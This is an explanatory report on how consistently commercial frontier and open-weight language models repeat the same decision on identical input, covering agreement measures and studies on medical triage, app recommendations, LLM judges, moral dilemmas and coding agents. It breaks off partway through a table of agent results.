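# Frontier and open-weight language models: how consistently they repeat a decision, and why they differ

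## What counts as making the same decision twice?

A large language model is a program that continues a text one piece at a time. If the text contains a form, a set of rules and an instruction to decide, the continuation is a decision, such as "approve" or "deny". The software usually picks each piece partly at random, so the same input can produce different decisions. Repeat consistency is how often a model gives the same decision when it receives identical input again. A run is a flip if its decision differs from that of another run on the same input.

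Much of the research compares commercial frontier models with open-weight models. Commercial frontier models are the most capable models of their time, and companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to them without releasing their trained parameters, or weights. Open-weight models can be of any size or quality, and anyone can download and run their weights. Several studies find the commercial models more consistent, while others find no difference or the reverse. The studies disagree partly because they define "the same decision" differently.

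In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, Kopka and Feufel (2026) had ten OpenAI models sort 45 real symptom descriptions into emergency, nonemergency or self-care. The descriptions came from a website where people ask doctors questions. One person asked whether to see a doctor about a pain near the chest or lungs that came at night when lying down, eased when upright and went away after a few minutes. Each model classified every description ten times, each time in a new conversation with the same instructions. The researchers measured agreement between runs with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all runs agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. With the plainest prompt, the median was 0.766, with GPT-4.1 at 0.963 and GPT-5.1 Thinking at 0.689. Two people who typed in the same symptoms could therefore get different advice, and the likelihood depended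 on the model. All ten models came from one company through one service, so open weights don't explain the differences.

### From a prompt to a decision

A model reads the prompt as a string of tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a score for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The probability p_i of token i is proportional to exp(z_i / T), where z_i is the token's score and T is the temperature. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If the instructions allow only the words APPROVE and DENY, a single draw can determine the decision.

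Lowering the temperature makes a model pick its most likely token more often, and raising it does the opposite. Suppose that at T = 1 a model answers APPROVE 70% of the time and DENY 30%. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between them, so 7 to 3 becomes 49 to 9, or about 84% and 16%. The split is about 94% to 6% at T = 0.3 and 60% to 40% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%, so the output should in theory never change, though hosted models still vary somewhat at that setting.

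A model often gives its verdict at the end of a written explanation, and it samples each word of that explanation too. An early difference in wording can lead to a different conclusion. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested five models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ten times each at temperature zero, and found less agreement between runs where the outputs were longer.

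The open-weight model Mixtral-8x7B has produced very different results in different set-ups. When Atil and colleagues tested it, all ten of its answers matched on 7% of college mathematics questions. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) mostly cut answers off after three tokens. There, the model repeated its choice at least nine times in ten on 98% of general-knowledge questions, even at temperature 1. The questions, prompts, servers and counting rules also differed, so output length is only one possible reason for the gap. A consistency figure therefore applies to a model in a particular set-up and may not hold in another.

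A researcher also has to say which part of the output is the decision. The loan prompt in *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for discrimination by AI agents, asks for both an approval decision and an interest-rate tier from 1 to 5. Two runs may both approve the loan but put the applicant in different tiers. Counting only approvals would miss that change, which the applicant might well consider a different decision. Atil and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by reporting two figures, one for the answer extracted from the text and one for the raw text. On a task about humorous misspellings of band and film names, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for 95.2% of questions, but the same text for none of them. For most decisions the extracted answer matters most, but differences in the rest of the text may cause errors in a program that parses it.

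### Measures of agreement

*Pairwise agreement* is the share of pairs of runs on the same input that end in the same decision. If a model picks option A with probability p and option B otherwise, two independent runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For a model that picks A 90% of the time, this is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%.

A stricter count is the share of cases with no flip in N runs. The probability that a single case has no flip is p^N + (1 − p)^N, or about 35% for p = 0.9 and ten runs. Atil and colleagues call this share the *total agreement rate*, written TARa@N for extracted answers and TARr@N for raw text. Pinhanez and colleagues count a question as consistent when at least nine of ten answers are the same.

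Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, mark each run as a success or a failure and compute C = (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is now the success rate. C is 0 for an even split and 1 when all runs come out the same. With two outcomes, it carries the same information as pairwise agreement, which equals (1 + C)/2. The score treats all failures as the same outcome, even when a model fails in two different ways and so has made two different decisions.

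All these measures give different numbers for the same behaviour.

| Measure | Value for a model that picks A 90% of the time |
|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 82% |
| At least 9 of 10 runs alike (Pinhanez and colleagues) | 74% |
| Outcome consistency C (Rabanser and colleagues) | 0.64 |
| No flip in 5 runs | 59% |
| No flip in 10 runs (TARa@10) | 35% |

A score of 82% in one paper and 35% in another may reflect how consistency was measured rather than a difference between the models. The number of runs matters as much as the formula, since the no-flip share can fall but never rise as runs are added. Temperature also matters. A model that splits 70 to 30 on a one-token decision at T = 1 has a pairwise agreement of 58%, which rises to 89% at T = 0.3. Kopka and Feufel left their models at 1. In *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Choi and colleagues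 (2026) gave 100 programming problems to 16 models five times each and set the temperature to 0.3 for all but one model.

Two models can have the same average agreement even if their inconsistency is spread differently across cases. Suppose one model splits 90 to 10 on every case, while another never varies on 64% of cases and splits 50 to 50 on the remaining 36%. Both have a pairwise agreement of 82%, but over ten runs, about 35% of cases stay free of flips in the first model and about 64% in the second. An operator could find the second model's unstable cases by repeating runs and pass them to a person, but the first model has no such group because all its cases are equally unstable.

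It is easy to misjudge which cases are unstable from only a few runs. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, looked for refund, warranty and claim requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approves and sometimes denies. They wrote 310 candidates, ran each four times and kept the 65 that were approved one to three times. In 34 further runs per request, only 24 of the 65 had approval rates between 25% and 75%. Roughly this result should be expected, because a request with a true split of 90 to 10 still gets a mixed result in four runs about a third of the time. One of the 65 requests came from a guest in a holiday flat whose hot water ran out after ten minutes of showering. The policy covered advertised amenities that do not work and excluded minor inconveniences, and the model approved the refund in three of six identical runs.

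For agents, which carry out a task over many steps, researchers mostly count successes. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of simulated customer service, introduced *pass^k*, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. It is the counterpart of the older *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If a task has n trials and c of them succeed, the estimates are

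pass^k = average of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. With nine successes in ten trials, 36 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 80%. In that 2024 experiment GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. Had every task carried the same 61% chance, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the successes must have clustered in tasks that the model nearly always completed. The simulated customer was a language model too, and its wording changed between runs, which makes pass^8 there a measure of more than exact repetition.

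*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats pass@k as an upper bound on success under repeated attempts and pass^k as a lower bound on consistent performance. The two can differ widely. For example, a model might pick option A 90% of the time. If A is right, the model's pass^10 is 35% and its pass@10 is almost 100%. If A is wrong, its pass^10 is almost zero and its pass@10 is 65%. Its repeat consistency is the same in both cases.

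Some decisions are ranked lists, for instance of job candidates, and for these "same or different" is too crude. *Rank-biased overlap*, which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced, compares two lists from the top down. At each depth d it takes A_d, the share of items that the two top-d lists have in common, and adds these shares with weights that shrink with depth. In the form that Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, give, with q for the persistence parameter that they write as p,

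RBO = ((1 − q)/q) × Σ_d A_d × q^d

The overlap score runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. A small q puts nearly all the weight on the first few places. If two long lists differ only in the order of their top two items, they disagree at depth 1 and agree at every greater depth, so the score equals q. The same two lists would score 0.9 if the researcher chose q = 0.9 and 0.5 if the researcher chose q = 0.5, which makes a score hard to interpret without its q. Swapping the second and third items instead lowers the score less, to about 0.96 at q = 0.9.

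### Rewording, agreement between models, and correctness

Papers use the word "consistency" for at least two other things. One is whether a model acts the same way when a request is reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Rabanser and colleagues treat this separately as prompt robustness, which they compute as accuracy on paraphrased instructions divided by accuracy on the originals. A model that always picks its most likely token could repeat its decision perfectly for each wording and still decide differently when the wording changes. Results can also vary more between repeats of the same prompt than between different prompts. In *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, an early test of GPT-4, repeating the same prompt accounted for 14% of the total variation in the triage results, and changing the prompt accounted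 for 4.2%. The test covered only one old model and one protocol, but it is enough to show that neither kind of consistency can be used as a measure of the other.

"Consistency" can also mean agreement between different models, which can be low even when each model repeats its own answers exactly. *Understanding Mobile App Recommendation Dynamics in General-Purpose LLMs* (2025) collected ten runs from each of ten models for the same requests. It used rank-biased overlap over the top 20 apps to measure both "internal" consistency, across the runs of one model, and "external" consistency, between models.

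For the person receiving the decision, correctness matters most. GPT-4.1, the most consistent model in the triage study, judged 13 self-care cases ten times each under the plain prompt and recommended self-care in none of the 130 runs. Five of the ten models had a kappa above 0.8, and none of those five was right on more than 5.4% of its self-care runs. A model that sends nearly everyone to a doctor will be very consistent. The variant o4 mini high, with a kappa of 0.701, was right on 48.5% of its self-care runs. It also reached the correct answer at least once in ten runs on 91.1% of all cases, compared with 66.7% for GPT-4.1. Its changing answers were a nuisance to any single user, but they were also a sign that it could reach the better answer.

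A similar pattern appears in programming. Qwen-Turbo, a lightweight model from Alibaba, had the lowest run-to-run variance of the 16 models that Zhou and colleagues tested under their more detailed prompt. It passed 34.4% of single runs and solved 32% of the problems in all five runs, so it was steady largely because it kept failing the same problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less steady, but it passed 53.8% of runs and solved 36% of problems every time, which made it slightly more useful even to someone who cannot retry.

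### What "frontier or open-weight" bundles together

A model could be both frontier and open-weight if a leading developer released the weights of its best model, since "frontier" describes capability and "open-weight" describes access. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, defines open weights as trained weights that anyone may download and run, and reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Few releases include all three. Of the sixteen notable releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none came with the account of its training data that the formal definition of open source requires.

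Size is also a separate property, since commercial developers sell small models alongside their flagships and some open-weight models are very large. An open-weight model can also outperform commercial ones. In the programming study, DeepSeek-R1, which has open weights, passed 84.2% of runs, compared with 59.6% for GPT-4.1 and 52.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The effect of size is hard to isolate even within one company's range. Yao, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the small, middle and large tiers of Claude and GPT models they tested differ in more than capability.

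Finally, serving means the machines and software that run the model and the settings they apply. A researcher can run open weights on a private computer and see every setting, or rent the same weights through a company's interface and see much less. Zhou and colleagues used such interfaces for all their models, one of which, OpenAI's o4-mini, does not let the user set a temperature. Pinhanez and colleagues used only open-weight models, partly because a commercial service may have undisclosed caches. A cache that returns a stored answer to a repeated question would make a model look perfectly steady even if its new answers would vary. A flagship model behind a commercial interface and a small model on a laboratory's own processor differ in capability, size, access and serving, so any of these could contribute to a stability gap between them.

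The best open-weight models are now fairly close to the best commercial ones in capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a commercial model first reached the best open-weight model's current score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, and the commercial leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average since January 2026 at four months on its own general index. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found a lag of 4 to 7 months on cyberattack and security tasks, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag at the upper end of that range for a newer model.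 The gap between a commercial flagship and an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters is much larger than any of these.

The two groups may also differ in how their developers trained them. A model first learns to continue text from an enormous body of writing, which produces a base model. The training that follows, called post-training, commonly has three parts, whose order and mixture vary by developer. In the imitation part, the model learns from example answers written by people or other models. Preference training teaches it which of several possible answers is better. In one form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained towards answers that the second model scores highly. Another form, constitutional training, replaces much of the human comparison with the judgement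 of an AI that applies written principles. The remaining part is reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result, such as a mathematics problem or a program that must pass its tests. Post-training changes the scores a language model gives to possible next words, and so how strongly it favours one decision, whereas temperature only rescales those scores when the model is used. Developers of open-weight models often publish both the base model and the post-trained one, so outsiders can measure how post-training affects repeat consistency. Outsiders can rarely make that comparison for the commercial flagships.

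## Are commercial frontier models steadier on single decisions?

Commercial frontier models have been steadier than open-weight models in some tests of single decisions but not others. The gap was large when models wrote a ranked list of apps, but close to zero, and sometimes reversed, when they chose between two answers at temperature zero. None of these tests matched the two groups on both model size and how they were served, so open weights are only one of several possible causes of the gap.

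### A large gap in app recommendations

*Understanding Mobile App Recommendation Dynamics in General-Purpose LLMs* shows the clearest gap. The researchers asked ten models for apps that do a particular job, with prompts such as "Recommend 20 apps to build photo collages". They sampled 100 jobs from 18 categories of the Google Play store and sent each request to each model ten times at default settings. They then used rank-biased overlap to compare the 45 pairs of lists from each set of ten runs, with the persistence parameter p (q in the formula above) set to 0.9.

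Four of the models ran on their developers' own services, and the researchers called this group "proprietary". The other six, the local group, ran on a laboratory workstation whose graphics card had 24 GB of memory. From each major open-weight family, the researchers chose the highest-ranked model that the workstation could run. The mean overlap was 0.804 for the "proprietary" group and 0.594 for the local group, and every local model scored below all four of the others.

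| Model | Where it ran | Weights | Mean overlap between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | Developer's service | Open | 0.883 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Developer's service | Closed | 0.864 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | Developer's service | Closed | 0.748 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Developer's service | Closed | 0.719 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Local workstation | Open | 0.640 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 3.1 24B, DeepSeek-R1 8B | Local workstation | Open | Between 0.500 and 0.640 (mean 0.606) |
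| Llama 4 Scout | Local workstation | Open | 0.500 |

Over ten runs, a model could name anywhere from 20 different apps, if it gave the same list every time, to 200, if it never repeated an app. Mistral Large 3 named 36 on average, Claude Opus 4.6 named 38 and Llama 4 Scout named 94. Lists from GPT-5.3 Chat and Claude Opus 4.6, models from rival companies, had an overlap of 0.602, which makes them about as similar as two lists from a typical local model asked the same question twice.

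The subject of the request affected the overlap even more than the choice of model did. Averaged over the models, the overlap was 0.905 for streaming music and 0.884 for creating playlists, but only 0.388 for customising themes and 0.298 for changing fonts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.326 on fonts, and GPT-5.3 Chat scored 0.282 on financial calculators. The researchers attribute the difference to the fact that a few famous apps dominate music, while no app dominates fonts, so a model has many equally plausible lists to choose from.

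The local models were also steady on streaming music, an easy subject. The mean across all models was 0.905, so the six local models must have averaged at least 0.84, even if all four models in the "proprietary" group scored a perfect 1. That is higher than GPT-5.3 Chat or Gemini 3 Flash averaged across all subjects. The gap between the groups was therefore at most 0.16 on streaming music, compared with 0.21 overall.

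More precise instructions mostly made the lists less steady. For 16 of the jobs, from a second, smaller set, the researchers added a ranking criterion such as price, security or user ratings, and ran each request five times. The overlap between runs fell for every model on average, by 0.038 across all models and criteria. It fell most for Llama 4 Scout (0.096), followed by Gemini 3 Flash (0.064). It fell by 0.014 for Claude Opus 4.6 and by only 0.006 for two of the local models, Qwen3 and Mistral Small. When the criterion was user ratings, Gemini's overlap fell by 0.313.

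Only two criteria, popularity and user engagement, made the lists slightly steadier on average. The researchers suggest that models rank by popularity unless told otherwise, and that they lack reliable information about current prices or ratings. If this is right, a model's apparent steadiness comes partly from naming the most famous products by default.

Turning on web search, which only the "proprietary" group could use, lowered that group's mean overlap on the same 16 jobs from 0.823 to 0.775. Most of the drop came from Gemini 3 Flash, which fell from 0.746 to 0.577, while the other three models barely changed. A commercial model that searches the web by default may therefore be less steady than its score in the table suggests.

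### The steadiest model has open weights

Mistral Large 3, the steadiest of the ten, is an open-weight model. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) announced its release on 2 December 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. The researchers used the model through Mistral's service, where it is named mistral-large-2512. The public download page for the weights, Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, has the same number in its title.

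The researchers had good practical reasons to use the service. The model has 675 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for any one token. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would need about 340 GB, fourteen times the memory of the laboratory's graphics card. Mistral AI describes running the model on a server with eight data-centre processors. An organisation with such a server could run it privately, so the need for expensive hardware doesn't make the model closed.

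Moving Mistral Large 3 to the open-weight group lowers the closed models' mean from 0.804 to 0.777 and raises the open-weight models' mean from 0.594 to 0.635. The gap shrinks by about a third, from 0.210 to 0.142. The two groups' scores also begin to overlap, because the highest score now belongs to an open-weight model.

By a rough calculation, the finding depended heavily on this one label. If steadiness were unrelated to the grouping, a given four of the ten models would take the top four places one time in 210, or about 0.5% of the time. After the move, the three closed models rank second, third and fourth. Three given models would rank at least that high by chance, judged by the sum of their ranks, 7 times in 120, or about 6% of the time. These figures are only a guide because the researchers did not pick their models at random, but a 6% chance is much weaker evidence than a 0.5% chance.

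Three developers had a model in each of the researchers' groups, which allows a comparison within each company:

- Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.079 more than its open-weight Gemma 3.
- OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Chat scored at least 0.108 more than its open-weight GPT-OSS.
- Mistral Large 3 scored at least 0.243 more than Mistral Small 3.1.

The widest of these differences is between the two Mistral models, and it is wider than the original gap between the two groups. Both models have open weights, so openness can't explain it. They differ in size, capability, the machines that ran them and possibly their default settings.

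The published comparison is between models run on their developers' services and models small enough for a modest workstation. The researchers warn that the memory limit makes it hard to fully separate the effect of openness from that of size. Moving Mistral Large 3 to the open-weight group makes the comparison one between closed and open weights, but six of the seven open-weight models are still small and run locally. The remaining gap of 0.142 could just as easily come from size or how the models are served as from openness.

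Mistral Large 3 is the only open-weight model in the study that is both very large and hosted by its developer, and it scored higher than all three closed models. One model is too few to establish that open weights make no difference. Part of its lead could also come from its settings, since Mistral AI recommends a temperature below 0.1 for everyday use and default temperatures vary between services. Still, its score is the study's most direct evidence on openness, and it weighs against a gap between open and closed models.

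### Little or no gap in verdicts with two options

A verdict of "harmful" or "not harmful" can change in only one way, unlike a ranked list of 20 apps, which can change in many. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested verdicts of this kind from LLM judges, which are language models that assess the output of other models. Most of the 534 test entries paired a question with a model's answer. The judge wrote a short explanation and then decided, for example, whether the answer encouraged harm, revealed personal information or could damage a brand's reputation.

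The stability test covered eight open-weight models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters and four commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash). Each model judged every entry five times with each of three prompts, at temperature zero. The lowest agreement between runs for any combination of model and prompt was 95.54%. Gemma 2 9B, one of the smallest models, was steadier than both GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Biskupski and Kleber concluded that the commercial models were, if anything, less consistent than the others. The choice of prompt changed agreement by at most 0.37%.

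If the 95.54% figure is pairwise agreement, the least steady judge changed its verdict at least once on 7% to 11% of the entries, or about 40 to 60 of the 534. The estimate is a range because an entry scores 60% when one of its five runs differs from the rest and 40% when two do. This inconsistency may be acceptable in a large automated survey of a chatbot's answers, where a few errors in either direction barely change the total. It is more of a problem if each verdict decides whether to block a particular message.

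The result seems to contradict the app study, but differences between the two tests could account for it. The judges ran at temperature zero, while the app study used default settings. The judges also had only two options, so a model that strongly prefers one can vary its explanation a good deal without changing its verdict. In the app study's ranked lists, almost any variation lowers the overlap score.

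Biskupski and Kleber had also screened their models before testing stability. They began with 37 and removed those that often failed to return a verdict in the required format. The rest had to reach a minimum F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The minimum was 0.85 for models with up to 9 billion parameters and 0.9 for larger and commercial ones. Apart from Qwen2.5 7B, no model with 8 billion parameters or fewer remained. Biskupski and Kleber also dropped some models because they were slow, and three OpenAI reasoning models because content filters blocked the test material.

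The accuracy threshold probably removed many of the least steady models, because a model that often guesses is likely to be both inaccurate and changeable. The study is therefore good evidence that an operator can find an open-weight judge as steady as GPT-4o by testing for accuracy first, but weaker evidence about how steady the typical open-weight model is. The threshold partly controlled for capability, but the other three properties that usually differ between the groups (size, access and serving) all varied. All twelve models are now several generations old.

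Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested models that make decisions without writing any text. These "decision models" take a case and a question with fixed options, and return a probability for each option in a single calculation. The option with the highest probability is the decision, so there is no random draw and no written explanation that could skew the decision. The best known is Jev, a closed model from TypeSafe. Perplexity's pplx-decider works the same way and has open weights.

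Subramanian sent 50 requests twice to each of five decision models hosted by outside companies, with caching turned off. Each request asked which of two answers to a question was better. Four models, including Jev and pplx-decider, made the same choice in every pair. The fifth, d1-ultra, made the same choice in 45 of the 47 pairs it completed (96%).

The probabilities behind the choices were less consistent. The open-weight pplx-decider returned exactly the same probabilities in both runs for all 50 requests, while Jev did so for 36% of them. Jev's probability for an option changed by 0.014 on average and by 0.070 at most. Changes this small alter a decision only when the two options are almost tied, and they altered none of Jev's decisions in this sample. They could matter more to an operator who sends every case below a fixed confidence level to a person, because a case just above that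 level in one run might fall below it in the next.

Fifty pairs without a flip are a small sample. A model with a true flip rate of almost 6% would still show no flips about one time in twenty. The test also doesn't measure the consistency of the usual commercial frontier models, because Subramanian compared the decision models with Claude and GPT models for accuracy but did not repeat the requests to those models. The test does show that an open-weight model on a hosted service can repeat its decisions perfectly, at least over 50 cases, when nothing in the process is random by design.

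### A large gap in moral dilemmas, among old models

The gap was large in an older test that gave models two-option choices at high temperatures. For *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) wrote 472 moral dilemmas in Chinese with the help of language models. In one, a divorced mother can't afford treatment for her seriously ill child. She can look for another legal way to pay, or enter a sham marriage with a foreigner whose country provides free care. The model had to choose an option and rate how firm its choice was from 1 to 3.

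The researchers put the same questions to four models in three identical rounds. ChatGLM2-6B has open weights and 6 billion parameters. The other three were commercial: Baidu's Ernie-Bot-turbo, Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table also converts the researchers' figures to pairwise agreement. With two options, three runs that don't all match contain exactly one matching pair, so the conversion is exact apart from rounding.

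| Model | Same option in all three rounds | Pairwise agreement on the option | Same firmness score in all three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2-6B (open weights) | 56% | 71% | 66% |
| Ernie-Bot-turbo | 98% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini Pro | 89% | 93% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89% | 93% | 55% |

ChatGLM's 56% was well above the 25% chance that three coin tosses all match, but far below the commercial models. Temperature is unlikely to explain the gap, because the settings were nearly equal, at 0.95 for ChatGLM and Ernie and 0.9 for Gemini and GPT-3.5, although the same temperature can affect one model more than another. Size, capability and training data all remain possible causes, and one small model can't represent open-weight models in general.

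ChatGLM's 56% also fits poorly with other figures from Liu and colleagues. When they compared its choices at five temperatures from 0 to 1, any two temperatures gave the same choice in 79% to 84% of cases. When they changed the gender of the people in the dilemmas, its choice stayed the same in 87%. Exact repeats should agree at least as often as runs with a different temperature or text, yet their pairwise agreement was only 71%. The 56% figure may therefore understate how steady ChatGLM was.

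The models rank differently on how consistently they repeat their firmness scores. GPT-3.5 chose the same option in all three rounds for 89% of the dilemmas but gave the same firmness score for only 55%, a lower share than ChatGLM. If an operator had planned to send the model's uncertain cases to a person, the set of uncertain cases would have kept changing, even though most of the choices stayed the same.

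Commercial models can also differ widely, as OpenAI's models did in Kopka and Feufel's test of medical advice. When a researcher compares one commercial model with one open-weight model, either model can therefore be the steadier one, depending on which commercial model the researcher picks.

### Studies that measured validity or changed the input

Sfeir, Nova and colleagues (2025), in *Can large language models assist choice modelling?*, also repeated identical prompts, but they counted valid answers rather than matching ones. They used the same prompt five times to ask each of twelve models for formulas that predict whether a traveller will go by car, bus, plane or train. They then fitted every formula to data on 1,000 trips and treated it as faulty if the fitting procedure failed or the result was implausible, for example if it implied that travellers prefer to pay more.

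The Llama and Gemma models proposed fewer formulas than the others, and a larger share of theirs were faulty. This result measures the quality of the formulas, not how consistently a model repeats them. A model that proposed a different valid formula in each of the five runs would look reliable by this count, even though it never repeated itself.

The grouping has the same flaw as the one in the app study. Sfeir and colleagues contrast closed models with "open-weight models", by which they mean Llama and Gemma, but their own table also lists DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Small as open, and both did well. DeepSeek proposed the best-fitting formula in the study, and Mistral produced many proposals with few faults over the five runs. The researchers mostly used the better-performing models through chat websites, but called Llama and Gemma from their own scripts. Their printed script for Llama 4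 Scout sets a high temperature of 1.2. The weak results of Llama and Gemma could therefore partly reflect how the researchers ran them.

*Found in Translation* (Gupta, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a model gives the same information in different languages. It did not repeat identical prompts. The study put 150 factual questions to twelve models in English and 30 other languages, translated the answers into English and checked how many claims each pair of answers shared. For example, Llama 3 8B explained Mendel's laws of inheritance in 365 words when asked in English. Its Hindi answer was 85 words long in translation, left out much of the content and contained false statements.

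All four commercial models scored higher than all eight open-weight models, with averages of 0.62 to 0.68 compared with 0.32 to 0.59. The gap was about three times as wide for languages in Indic scripts, where the commercial models averaged 0.59 and the open-weight models 0.26, as for languages in the Latin script, where the averages were 0.70 and 0.59. This suggests that much of the gap comes from how proficient the models are in each language.

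Gupta and colleagues also tested whether replies to people in distress showed the same kinds of empathy in each language, and the groups' scores overlapped. GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.82, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.60, the same as the open-weight Gemma 2 27B and less than the much smaller Aya Expanse 8B, which scored 0.65.

As with rewording, a model could score badly on either of these tests without ever flipping on an identical prompt.

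## Are commercial frontier models steadier as agents that take many steps?

Agents that run on commercial frontier models have been steadier than those on small or older open-weight models, but the gap looks much smaller for the best recent open-weight models. Commercial models also differ widely in steadiness, and their ranking changes from test to test.

### How two runs of the same task drift apart

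An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads the task, chooses an action such as opening a file, reads the result and chooses the next action. The software around the model, called a scaffold, supplies the tools, carries out the actions and adds each result to the text the model reads next.

Two runs of an agent are guaranteed identical input only at the first step. Suppose a coding agent fixing a bug opens the failing test in one run and searches for the error message in another. From then on the model reads different text in each run, so it could act differently even if it always picked its most likely token. If two matching runs had a 98% chance of still matching after each step, about 67% of such pairs would be identical after 20 steps and about 36% after 50.

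An agent can reach the same result through different sequences of steps. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents used a similar mix of actions from run to run but in a different order. For example, an agent might read the source code before the test in one run and after it in another, then write the same fix both times. The order may not matter to someone who only needs the fix, but an auditor checking how the agent worked would have to follow a new sequence for every run.

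Turning off random sampling doesn't make agents fully repeatable. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero for every model that allowed it, and agents still often failed in some runs at tasks they completed in others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* also includes an experiment with randomness switched off.

If steps fail independently, an agent that completes 95% of single steps will complete only about 36% of 20-step tasks. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on chains of up to 20 linked subtasks, using simulated web services that the agents reached through APIs, the interfaces that programs use to exchange data. Across all models, agents completed 93% of single subtasks and 74% of 20-subtask chains, leaving out two groups of chains that contained many tasks no model could complete. If the subtasks had failed independently, agents would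 have completed 41% of the chains.

Part of the difference comes from the grading, which checks only the final result and the earlier steps it depends on. The researchers suggest that the rest arises because an agent that handles the early part of a job tends to handle the later part too. In 77% of the failed runs on these chains, the agent made all the right changes but returned a wrong or incomplete answer. Nearly all of those failures came from two of the nine chains, so they are better evidence about particular tasks than about long tasks in general.

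Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, conclude the opposite, that success falls faster than it would if steps were independent. They treat a long task as about four times the length of a short one, so they predict its success rate by raising the short-task rate to the fourth power. This formula predicts 33% for Qwen3 30B, which achieved 22%, and 74% for DeepSeek V3, which achieved 85%. But eight of their ten models did better on long tasks than the formula predicts, so their data mostly agree with those of Wan and colleagues. Longer tasks are harder, but an agent can still complete some of them almost every time.

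### Claude and Llama coding agents

*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) contains the largest reported gap in how agents work. It analyses 9,191 records of agents trying to fix reported issues in real software projects. Three of the agents used commercial models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o), and three used open-weight Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

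Their metric compares how the agent worked, whether or not the run succeeded. They calculate it in five steps:

1. They describe each run with 12 numbers, such as the number of steps, the average message length, the shares of steps that search, view or edit files, and the share that show errors.
2. They train a classifier to predict from these numbers whether a run succeeded. The classifier that scores a run has never seen that run in training.
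3. They use a method called SHAP to split each prediction into 12 contributions, one for each number. Added to a baseline, the contributions give the predicted log-odds of success.
4. They treat the contributions as a vector and compare two runs, a and b, by cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| |b|). The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
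5. They average the similarity over all pairs of runs. For repeated attempts, they do this within each task that has at least three runs and then average over the tasks.

For example, suppose a run's short length adds 0.4 to its predicted log-odds, its low error rate adds 0.3, and no other feature contributes. If the same two features add 0.2 and 0.15 in a second run, the similarity between the runs is 1, because the contributions have the same proportions. If a third run is long and full of errors, and these features subtract 0.4 and 0.3, its similarity to the first run is −1.

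| Agent | Success rate | Similarity on the same task | Similarity across all tasks | Tasks with three or more runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 0.807 | 0.833 | 60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38% | 0.564 | 0.766 | 60 |
| Llama 405B | 26% | 0.348 | 0.071 | 100 |
| Llama 70B | 17% | 0.305 | 0.065 | 132 |
| Llama 8B | 15% | 0.319 | 0.086 | 261 |

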